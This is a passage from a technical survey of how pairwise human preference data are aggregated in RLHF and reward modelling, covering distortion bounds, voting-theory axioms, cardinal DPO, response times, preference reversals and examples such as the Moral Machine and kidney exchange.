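if the types are equally common. With two types whose gaps are 1 and −3, agreement on $B$ is 7.4 times as common as agreement on $A$, and taking the logarithm and halving it gives the correct average of −1. But the two types agree only 29% of the time, so the method throws away 71% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three types, for any loss that trains the chatbot directly and leads to the right answer.

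In a test with simulated annotators, the unanimous answers raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers drew new answers for each pair until all three types agreed, then counted the result as one label. They suggest it would be more practical to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, if developers can tell the types apart.

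Averages like these weight people equally only if everyone's noise has the same spread. Otherwise, people who choose more consistently count for more, even if they are consistent only because they read more attentively.

### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can be. They let each person's utilities lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and assume everyone follows Bradley–Terry with the same sharpness $\kappa$. A person then picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 with probability $\sigma(\kappa)$, which is 99.3% when $\kappa = 5$. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any chatbot could achieve to the average utility the method delivers with unlimited data, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

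Some distortion is unavoidable if each person gives one answer. Let $\kappa = 5$, and suppose a fifth of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The special answer then wins 50% of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. Nobody could pick it out from the data, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

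$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many answers to choose from. This is 2.5 for $\kappa = 5$ and close to $\kappa/2$ for larger values.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It doesn't use the scores, and instead treats training as a game between two chatbots, each trying to write the answer people would prefer. It looks for a chatbot that no rival can beat more than half the time on average. The table gives approximate distortions when $\kappa$ is large.

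| Method | No need to stay near the starting model | Must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2/4$ | At least exponential in $\kappa$ |
| Nash learning | $\kappa/2$ | $\kappa/2$ |

The exponential figure comes from cases like this one, again with $\kappa = 5$. For 97% of people, answer $Z$ has utility 1, $X$ has 0.2 and $Y$ has 0. For the other 3%, $Y$ has utility 1 and the other two have 0. In a direct comparison, 71% choose $X$ over $Y$. But if $Z$ makes up 99% of the pool, the scores of $X$ and $Y$ depend mostly on how often they beat $Z$. $Y$ does so 3.6% of the time and $X$ 3.2%, so $Y$ gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never writes $Z$, training can only shift the chatbot between $X$ and $Y$. It shifts towards $Y$, which has an average utility of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for $X$.

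These are worst cases, so a developer can't use them to predict the loss. The example also requires training answers very unlike those the starting model writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. Their warning about leaderboards may be more pressing. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots with the same Bradley–Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked ones more often. When answers aren't paired independently, the distortion of such a fit has no upper limit.

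### Tests from voting theory

Social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions, evaluates voting rules by general requirements called axioms. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) applies four of them to utilities fitted with a separate, unconstrained score for each option. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone fits both satisfy two of these axioms, Pareto efficiency and monotonicity. Pareto efficiency requires that $A$ score no lower than $B$ if $A$ beats $B$ and does better than $B$ against every other option. Monotonicity requires that an extra verdict for $A$ over $B$ never lower $A$'s score or raise $B$'s score relative to that of any other option.

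The fits fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires them to return the majority ranking whenever the majorities form one. The majorities rank the three poems $ABC$, but the fit ranks them $BAC$. Bradley–Terry departs from 16.6% of randomly generated majority rankings of three options. In the example where Noothigattu and colleagues found the failure, the percentages are 60% for $a$ over $b$, 60% for $a$ over $c$ and 91% for $b$ over $c$. The fit to these percentages puts $b$ first even when each pair is compared equally often, although two later papers attribute the failure to the example's unequal numbers of comparisons.

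The fits also fail separability, since one option can outscore another in each of two datasets but score lower in the combined data. Noothigattu and colleagues find both failures defensible because, in their examples, the fit goes against a slim majority to match a much stronger one elsewhere.

The results are worse when the scores come from features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank $B$ above $A$ even though everyone prefers $A$. Hollender and Kraiczy explain how this happens. A reader might care a lot about rhyme and a little about humour. She compares a plain poem, a much funnier one, and a third that rhymes slightly more than the plain poem but is slightly less funny. She prefers the third poem to the plain one. If the total size of the weights is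 limited, the fit puts nearly all the weight on humour, where the poems differ most, and so ranks the plain poem above the third. Disagreement between readers can impose such a limit, because larger weights make the predictions worse for whoever disagrees.

More flexible reward models can fail in similar ways. Hollender and Kraiczy construct examples for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded weights. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, weighted sums of features respect unanimous preferences when the compared pairs differ equally in every direction. Ge and colleagues design a rule that respects both unanimous preferences and majority rankings, but it replaces the usual training loss with a procedure based on counting majority wins.

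Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works so well despite breaking so many rules because developers usually pay for only one verdict on each pair. If the recorded verdicts on a set of answers form a ranking, the fit returns that ranking, and if one answer beats all the others, it comes first. But the "majority" on each pair is then a single person. If a different randomly chosen reader judges each pair of the three poems, the majority's favourite, $A$, wins both its comparisons only 30% of the time, while $B$ wins both of its own 36% of the time. The fit therefore matches the recorded verdicts but puts $A$ first less often than $B$. A network trained on many similar prompts also pools their verdicts through shared features, which brings the fit back towards average win rates.

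Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers who collect several verdicts per pair keep only the majority verdict. If each answer has its own free score, the fit then ranks answers by how many others they beat, which is Copeland's voting rule. This method respects majority rankings and unanimous preferences, but it treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one.

### Incentives to misreport

An annotator who wants a particular poem to win can sometimes help it by lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models share this weakness with Borda voting. In the example, $A$ comes second because $B$ does so well against $C$. If three in ten of $A$'s supporters claim to prefer $C$ to $B$, $B$'s average win rate drops from 62.5% to 54%, and $A$ comes first with 55%. If all of them do, $C$, the poem they like least, comes first.

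Monotonicity does not prevent this, because a dishonest vote for $C$ over $B$ hurts $B$ just as an honest vote for $A$ over $B$ helps $A$. The argument shows that an incentive to lie exists, but not that annotators act on it. A paid annotator who sees two answers to a stranger's question has little reason to lie and little idea which answers compete. An organised group of users rating a chatbot's political answers might have a reason to lie and know which answers compete.

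### Choosing between the rules

Knowing everyone's utilities exactly wouldn't settle which poem a chatbot should write. With the utilities in the table of three groups, average utility selects $C$, Borda selects $B$ and majority rule selects $A$. Choosing among these rules is a moral decision about whose preferences count and how much.

The case for average utility is that it takes account of how much each person stands to gain or lose. The students who need a grant lose out under a rule that ignores this. Shirali and colleagues add the technical argument that a rule that combines people's utilities for each answer separately has to be a weighted average. Otherwise, its ranking of the answers could change when someone's scale is given a different zero, and the choice of zero is arbitrary. That excludes rules such as maximising the utility of the worst-off person. The argument doesn't fix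 the weights, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. The case against average utility is that someone has to decide how one person's unit compares with another's, and a few people with extreme tastes can outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be quite dangerous.

Majority rule needs no such comparison between people. Each person counts once, nobody gains by exaggerating, and the result for $A$ against $B$ doesn't depend on whether $C$ is among the options. That seems right for contested questions on which people have an equal claim to be heard. But a slim majority that barely cares always defeats a minority with a great deal at stake, and sometimes majorities prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$, which leaves no winner.

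Borda rewards answers that do well across the whole population. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the rule as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement, which may suit a chatbot that has to give strangers a single answer. Borda also partly reflects how strongly people prefer one option to another, since a reader who ranks many options between two poems probably sees a large difference between them. But the number of options in between depends on which ones happen to be in the pool, and that dependence is hard to defend as a moral principle. Developers who train on pooled comparisons get something close to Borda whether or not they have considered other rules.

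Unlike an election, a chatbot doesn't always have to pick one winner. If people split 60–40 between two answers, Xiao and colleagues consider it fairer for the chatbot to give each answer in that proportion than to give only the more popular one. A chatbot could do better still if it can tell which group a user belongs to. In the college example, it could ask students whether they need financial help. A single policy for everyone may be preferable for matters such as factual truth or safety, as Shirali and colleagues note, and someone then has to choose the rule.

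## Strength of preference and trade-offs between questions

Even when only one person's preferences count, a developer needs to know how strong they are, because a chatbot answers many different questions. Suppose a developer with settled preferences compares two versions of her chatbot on three prompts. Version A corrects dangerous medical advice on one prompt, and version B corrects a spelling mistake on each of the others. She prefers B's answer on two prompts and A's on one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 dollars to her and each spelling correction is worth 20 cents, A is much better overall.

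The example is adapted from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). Her three verdicts are ordinal data, which show only which answer is better. To choose between the versions, she needs cardinal data, which also show how much better it is.

A Bradley–Terry fit takes its cardinal scores from choice frequencies, which measure how reliably one answer wins, not necessarily how much the difference matters. If both kinds of correction win 99% of their comparisons, the fit gives each corrected answer the same lead, even if one correction matters more. Most training data also contain only one verdict per pair, so they don't record a choice frequency for each pair.

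### Why prompt-by-prompt verdicts don't determine the best chatbot

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only verdicts about which of two answers is better can always find the chatbot a person likes best. Their proof needs just two chatbots and two prompts, with each chatbot giving the better answer to one prompt. Two developers can agree about which answer is better on each prompt but prefer different chatbots because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their verdicts are identical, so any method picks the same chatbot for both, and one developer doesn't get the chatbot they prefer. This happens even though the verdicts contain no errors, and collecting more of them wouldn't help.

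The result depends on a trade-off between prompts. If one chatbot could make all three corrections, the developer would prefer it however she weighted the prompts, and her verdicts would be enough to find it. There is also no trade-off when a system generates several answers to each prompt and keeps the best, as Sun and colleagues have in mind, because its choice on one prompt doesn't limit its choice on another. In training, however, one network has to produce all the answers, and the KL penalty limits how much it can change in total.

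Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began. Trade-offs would produce this pattern, but so could overfitting or mistaken labels.

The developer could avoid the problem by comparing whole chatbots, since a single verdict would then reflect all her priorities. But she would have to read many conversations first. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that an annotator might need weeks to decide between two leading chatbots.

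### Asking what an improvement is worth

They propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. If $w$ is the amount for replacing $y$ with $y'$, the reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

so the gap between two scores estimates an amount of money. Putting DPO's implicit rewards into the same formula gives a version of DPO that trains the chatbot directly, called cardinal DPO. With accurate amounts for every pair of answers, maximising the average reward selects the best available chatbot.

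Five annotators gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, taken from Chatbot Arena and one of Anthropic's datasets. They reported informally that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing. Whitfill and Slocum then used each training method to predict amounts for new pairs, and cardinal DPO's squared error was 55.92% lower than ordinary DPO's. The amounts therefore follow a pattern that a network can learn. But the test favours cardinal DPO, because it was trained on the same kind of judgement from the same few people. Ordinary DPO's rewards also have an arbitrary unit, so unless they are rescaled, they can have a large squared error even when they rank the improvements correctly.

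Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts refute Bradley–Terry, because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This is weak evidence, because Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic shape for the noise in a single comparison, whereas the distribution of amounts over thousands of pairs also depends on how much the answers differ.

A small experiment gives more direct support, because it tested the methods against annotators' own choices between chatbots, which are what the developer wants to predict. Annotators judged pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then as wholes. Cardinal DPO gave more weight to the chatbot they preferred as a whole in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. Both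 methods count as right when the annotator was indifferent.

In a simulation with a reward model standing in for the human, cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward. That was close to a best case, because the training data contained the exact size of every gap. The last experiment trained full chatbots on the real amounts:

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
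| Preferred answer, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred answer, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO was designed to do better on substantive differences at the expense of style, and it did. Another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged which differences were substantive. The gains were modest, and both chatbots lost almost every comparison with GPT-4.

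The amounts have several weaknesses. Nobody paid anything, and people may offer imaginary money more freely than real money. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, only the unit would change, but annotators who exaggerate most when a topic sounds serious would distort the trade-offs. The method also treats a 5-dollar improvement as five times as valuable as a 1-dollar one. A dollar means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of wealth but also any real difference in how much people care. An annotator who doesn't recognise the medical advice as dangerous will name the wrong amount, just as she would pick the wrong answer.

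### Treating questions as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, use an analogy to elections to study how much a developer can lose by relying on ordinal data. Each query is a voter, and each of the chatbot's strategies for answering is a candidate. A query's ballot ranks the strategies by how useful their answers to it are. In this model, the chatbot learns a fixed set of strategies early on, and later training changes only which strategy it uses for which queries. The chatbot can't tell some queries apart, so it has to treat them alike.

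The table puts numbers on their simplest case, in which the chatbot must use one strategy for three queries.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $C$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

$C$ has the highest total, although it isn't the best strategy for any single query. $A$ wins 67% of its comparisons, $C$ 50% and $B$ 33%, so standard RLHF, which follows the Borda count, chooses $A$. No other method could reliably do better, because if $C$ were worth only 0.1 on the third query, every comparison would come out the same way, but $A$ would have the highest total.

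The loss can be much larger with more strategies. Suppose a chatbot has 100 strategies and can't distinguish ten equally common kinds of query, each with a different best strategy. For nine kinds, the choice hardly matters because every strategy is worth about 0.01. For the tenth, the best strategy is worth 1 and the others nothing. Rankings don't reveal which kind is the tenth. Whatever mix of strategies a training method produces, the chatbot must use at least one of the ten best strategies no more than 10% of the time, and that could be the one that matters. Average utility would then be at most 0.019, while always using the right strategy would give 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 kinds of query, the factor is about 51.

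Zhao and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every chatbot in their model and every training method, with a loss factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. The loss remains even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. It also arises when everyone agrees, unlike the distortion that comes from a divided population.

Bradley–Terry noise may or may not help. In the usual form, with weights of $e^u$, a utility gap of 1 gives a 73% choice share and a gap of 0.01 gives 50.2%, so the frequencies show which query has more at stake. But Zhao and colleagues also consider weights equal to the utilities themselves:

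$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{u_A}{u_A + u_B}$$

If an option's utility is its weight, utilities of 1 and 0.5 give a share of 67%, and so do utilities of 0.01 and 0.005. We can't infer the stakes from these frequencies, and the possible loss grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies. (It can grow faster than in the noiseless case because this result lets some queries matter more than others in total.) A version that differs only in defining utility as the logarithm of the weight fits the same choices equally well, so comparisons can't show which definition is right.

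Zhao and colleagues defend the fixed set of strategies as a model of real training by citing evidence that later training mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. They also suggest that $C$ could be backtracking, where a chatbot stops to check and revise its reasoning. When they analysed answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, they found that most of its backtracking served no purpose. This suggests that the model backtracked often everywhere because it couldn't detect when checking was necessary.

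For each of 50 questions, they then paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't. Another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, acted as the annotator and usually chose the direct answer. These pairs resemble only the first two queries in the table, where checking is unnecessary. They leave out cases like the third, where the direct answer is wrong and an annotator would presumably prefer the one that checked. The test shows that comparisons can discourage backtracking when it isn't needed, but not that they discourage it overall. The theorem also describes a worst case. Real chatbots can at least partly distinguish hard questions from easy ones, which reduces the loss.

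Even a little cardinal data, such as numerical ratings, can help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that uses ratings to keep the loss factor below a constant. The number of ratings it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. In practice, annotators might provide cardinal data by flagging especially bad answers.

### When noise reveals strength

The case for inferring strength of preference from inconsistency in choices starts with experiments on perception. People pick the brighter of two lights or the louder of two sounds more reliably as the difference grows, which Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, call perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. The same pattern holds for some preferences. In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee studied people's decisions to accept or refuse bets. They treated bets that people accepted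 about half the time as points of indifference and used them to estimate the utility of money. On the remaining bets, people chose the better option more often when the estimated utility gap was larger.

To compare strength of preference across pairs, an analyst has to assume that the noise has the same distribution in every pair. Then, if $A$ beats $B$ more often than $C$ beats $D$, the utility gap between $A$ and $B$ must be larger than the gap between $C$ and $D$, even if the shape of that distribution is unknown. Economists call models with this assumption Fechnerian, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 1958 paper by Debreu for the idea. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model are both Fechnerian.

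The assumption is partly testable. Whenever $A$ beats $B$ more often than $C$ beats $D$, $A$ must also beat $C$ more often than $B$ beats $D$, because both statements amount to

$$u_A + u_D > u_B + u_C$$

But if $A$ and $B$ answer one prompt while $C$ and $D$ answer another, this test requires comparisons across prompts, which annotators rarely make. So ordinary training data can't show whether the noise is the same for every prompt, which matters for trade-offs between prompts.

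In the opening example, the noise can't have the same width on every prompt. If it were 1 dollar throughout, a 20-cent spelling correction would win only 55% of its comparisons, but people who notice a spelling mistake choose the corrected version nearly every time. A noise width of 4 cents for spelling and 20 dollars for medicine would make both corrections win 99.3% of the time. The noise seems to depend on how easily people can see which answer is better. An annotator without medical training might choose the safe advice only 60% of the time, which would make it look less important than the spelling. Equal noise is more plausible when the options differ in similar ways, as two bets or two goldfish poems do.

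Without an assumption about noise, choice frequencies don't even show which option has the higher average utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a person who chooses between one dollar for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 dollars, and whose attitude to risk varies from day to day. She takes the certain dollar 60% of the time. But when she prefers the gamble, she tends to prefer it by a lot, so its average utility is 1.05, compared with 1 for the certain dollar. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the certain dollar has the higher average utility.

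### Response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using the time people take to choose, since close choices usually take longer. They assume that a larger utility gap at the moment of choice means a faster answer, but they don't need to know the exact relationship. Suppose an analyst counts only the choices made within some time limit. If people choose $A$ at least as often as $B$ under every limit, then $A$'s average utility is at least as high as $B$'s, whatever the shape of the noise. In the gambling example, the fastest fifth of choices are all for the gamble, but people choose the certain dollar more often overall. Neither option passes the test, so the analyst draws no conclusion rather than a wrong one.

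We can also use response times to compare the strength of preferences in different pairs if the noise is symmetric. Suppose someone chooses $A$ over $B$ with probability $p$, and let $m$ be the average utility gap. By symmetry, the gap exceeds $2m$ as often as it falls below zero, which is $1-p$ of the time. Since larger gaps produce faster choices, the fastest fraction $(1-p)/p$ of the choices of $A$ are those with a gap above $2m$. If $p$ is 75%, that is the fastest third, and the slowest time in that third is how long a choice takes when the gap is exactly $2m$. If this cutoff time is shorter for one pair than for another, the first pair has the larger average gap, even if the two pairs have different amounts of noise.

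This seems to be what the developer needs, provided that a given utility gap leads to the same speed on every prompt. But a reader can spot a misspelled word in a second and may need minutes to check a dose, so going by her response times, the spelling would seem to matter more. The method also needs many choices on the same pair when one answer wins 99.3% of the time, because it then relies on the fastest 0.7% of choices. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) studies the approach more generally and works out which features of the utility distribution response times can reveal under different assumptions.

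Reward modelling usually has only one verdict per pair, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times across different pairs. It does this only within groups, such as the answers of a single annotator, to avoid mixing slow and fast readers. The method ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons a larger gap in reward between the two options, using a Plackett–Luce model in which the items are comparisons.

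In simulations, the method used 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. It performed poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of judgements by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were misleading because the annotators also had to rate strength and write justifications. The method worked better when it used agreement between annotators as the sign of strength, raising accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement has the same limitation as choice frequency, because everyone can agree even when the preference is weak, as when one option has a spelling mistake.

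### Ratings and comparisons

Developers can also ask annotators to rate each answer, or to say how much better the winner is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of judgement on the same answers. Annotators rated each answer on five-point scales, then marked the better one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons captured differences too fine for the rating scale.

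Annotators agreed only moderately on which option was better and by how much, with a score of 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarded pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. Much of the increase therefore comes from removing disagreement.

They tested two ways of using the strength labels, coded as $m = 1$, 2 or 3. The margin method subtracts $m$ from the reward gap inside the Bradley–Terry loss, so stronger preferences require larger gaps. The scaled method multiplies the loss by $m$, so a "much better" verdict counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench.

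| Training loss | Starting from a general language model | Starting from a model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, so neither format was clearly better, and the best result in the table used both. Kaufmann and colleagues found a smaller benefit from stated strength, 0.6 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. These benchmarks test whether a reward model picks the better answer, but not whether its scores reflect how much one improvement matters compared with another. The labels can't establish that either, because raters may not mean the same thing by "much better" for a poem as for medical advice.

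When the goal is to measure a single quality, comparing can beat scoring even though a score contains more detail. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments, each with 100 crowdworkers. Some workers gave numbers and others only said which of two items had the higher number. In all seven, comparing was faster and produced fewer errors or disagreements about order. For three tasks with known answers, the researchers also estimated the actual quantities from five workers' answers:

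| Task | Order errors: comparing / scoring | Median time: comparing / scoring | Estimation error: comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 84 s / 305 s | 0.168 / 0.330 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 66 s / 134 s | 0.444 / 0.508 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 144 s / 525 s | 0.358 / 0.350 |

Scoring did slightly better than comparing only for spelling mistakes, where comparing was nearly as error-prone as scoring. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves a matching rule: when noise is normally distributed, the better method depends on the two noise levels and the range of the qualities, but not on the number of items or answers. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a small trial of both methods on items with known answers. Their estimates from comparisons assume Thurstone's model with equal noise for every pair and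 a known range of true values. A developer who weighs a spelling mistake against a medical error has neither equal noise nor a known range.

### Lotteries and comparisons between improvements

Choices between lotteries can measure strength of preference without anyone having to state a number. The developer could choose between a chatbot that always corrects the spelling mistake and one that corrects the medical advice with probability $q$. If she is indifferent when $q$ is 0.2%, the medical correction is worth 500 times as much to her. About a dozen error-free choices, each halving the remaining range, would locate her point of indifference to within 0.03 percentage points.

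A chatbot is a kind of lottery, since it gives each possible answer with some probability. Whitfill and Slocum use this to adapt a standard theorem about choice under uncertainty. If someone's preferences between chatbots are complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing both chatbots with the same third one never changes which she prefers, then she ranks chatbots by their average reward. Her preferences determine the reward except for its unit and a constant for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum leave lottery questions for future work.

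The condition about mixing is the weak point, because people often violate it. Few people have a good feel for a probability of 0.2%. Lottery choices are also noisy, so the analyst again needs an assumption about the noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a study by Buschena and Zilberman in which the same data favoured alternatives to expected utility under the assumption of equal noise across choices, but not when the noise could vary.

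The developer could instead ask herself which of two corrections matters more. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Suppes and Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, such comparisons of improvements determine utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit. One comparison is enough for the case of two chatbots and two prompts. For the three prompts in the opening example, comparing single corrections isn't enough, because the medical correction could matter more than either spelling correction but less than both together. She would also have to compare it with the two together, or with other improvements of intermediate size.

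## Whether choices between pairs express people's values

Even if we knew exactly how often people choose each option from every pair, and how strongly they feel, we wouldn't know whether the resulting utilities describe anyone's values. Suppose a survey asks a woman which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and she clicks on the patient with two children. Her click is a choice. It expresses a preference if she favours that patient and hasn't misread the screen. Her preference is a considered judgement if it would survive more time, more facts and a good argument for the other patient. That judgement may rest on a value, such as concern for children who depend on a parent, which would also guide her in cases the survey doesn't mention.

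People's choices between two options don't always express their values. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choosing something isn't the same as preferring it. Someone who takes the smaller slice of cake out of politeness may still want the larger one. Lambert also cites Albert Hirschman's point that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker may wish she didn't crave cigarettes. A random utility model fitted to her purchases would give cigarettes a high utility and predict her next purchase well, but it wouldn't represent that wish.

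### How the question changes the answer

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other. Suppose a woman can have a 90% chance of 10 dollars or a 10% chance of 90 dollars. She chooses the safer bet, but when she prices each bet separately, she asks 8 dollars for the safer one and 12 for the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments, but in 1979 they found the same reversals when people played for real money.

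Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the cause in 1990 by adding a third option, a sure amount such as 10 dollars that fell between the two prices. If the woman takes the 10 dollars over the long shot, her price of 12 was too high given her own choices. If she prefers the long shot to 10 dollars, and 10 dollars to the safer bet, her choices form a cycle. They attributed most of the reversals to overpricing of the long shot and only about a tenth to cycles.

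A random utility model may fit people's choices well and still conflict with the prices they set. If people set both prices from one draw of their utilities, the share who price the long shot higher would equal the share who choose it. People may weigh the same qualities differently when they name an amount than when they choose, which is a reason for caution about the dollar amounts that Whitfill and Slocum collected from annotators.

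Seeing options together also changes how people judge them. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, about $27 against $19. People who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary, about $24 against $20. A torn cover is easy to judge alone, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Annotators who compare chatbot answers also see the options together, while a user normally sees a single answer and may never notice the quality that decided the comparison.

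A third option can also affect how people choose between two others. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto added a decoy to pairs of products. The decoy was clearly worse than one product but not clearly worse than the other, and adding it made people choose the first product more often. As explained earlier, no random utility model allows an option's share to rise, say from 40% to 50%, when the menu grows. Later experiments often failed to find the decoy effect when people saw pictures instead of tables of numbers, so its importance in ordinary life is disputed. Pairwise data can't reveal the effect because each menu has only two options.

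Random utility models treat many influences other than people's values as randomness, but these influences can still change the estimated utilities. Suppose 80% of people choose policy $A$ over policy $B$ when the question mentions lives saved, and 40% choose it when the question mentions deaths. If half the people see each wording and nobody records which, $A$ wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model fits this exactly with a utility gap of 0.41. If 90% see the first wording, $A$ wins 76% of the time and the gap is 1.15. The estimated utilities therefore depend on how often the survey used each wording. An analyst who records the wording can measure its effect, but she still has to decide which version, if either, reveals what people really think.

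### Voting on a car's emergency decisions

Moral questions are a hard test of whether choices express values, because few people have practised answering them and a mistake could matter a great deal. The largest collection of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one dilemma of this kind, the car can either stay on course and hit a wall, killing all three people inside, including a child, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog, who are crossing against the light.

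*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each. It describes each outcome by features such as the number of victims and their age, gender and species. The system fits a Thurstone model to each person's answers, combines these models into one, and uses it to predict how society would vote on a new dilemma. A car would use the system only if there were no technical way to avoid the accident and no legal rule determined what to do.

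The system seems to make it unnecessary to decide which voting rule is fair. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if a Thurstone or Plackett–Luce model describes society's preferences, the option with the highest fixed utility wins or ties under Borda, Copeland, plurality and every other rule that meets some mild conditions. But average utility, Borda and majority rule each selected a different poem for the three groups of readers discussed earlier. The rules agree in this system because it merges the individual models before any vote takes place, and the combined model has a single utility scale, which can't represent divisions like those between the readers.

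*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses these data to fit a Bradley–Terry model with 24 moral features for each country, then treats the 137 countries that remain after screening as voters. For each new dilemma, a country votes for the outcome with the higher fitted score. A country whose people would split 51–49 therefore votes the same way as a unanimous one. The dilemmas are random combinations of feature values, so many may not match any accident that visitors to the website judged.

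The comparisons don't show whether people think a feature ought to count. Someone who usually saves the woman over the man might, on reflection, reject a rule that self-driving cars should consider gender. Researchers have to ask about that separately, as one group did for kidney allocation.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors, and an algorithm chooses the matches. Often several sets of trades tie for the largest possible number of transplants. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tested whether public opinion could break these ties.

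The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes a policy on allocating kidneys morally ought or ought not to consider. Most people said it ought not to consider race. Age was the most popular attribute, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, but the question had given age as an example, which the researchers acknowledge probably affected the answers. They then described eight patients, each aged 30 or 70, a rare or heavy drinker before diagnosis, and either otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people each chose between the patients in all 28 pairs. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank was chosen in 94% of his comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6%.

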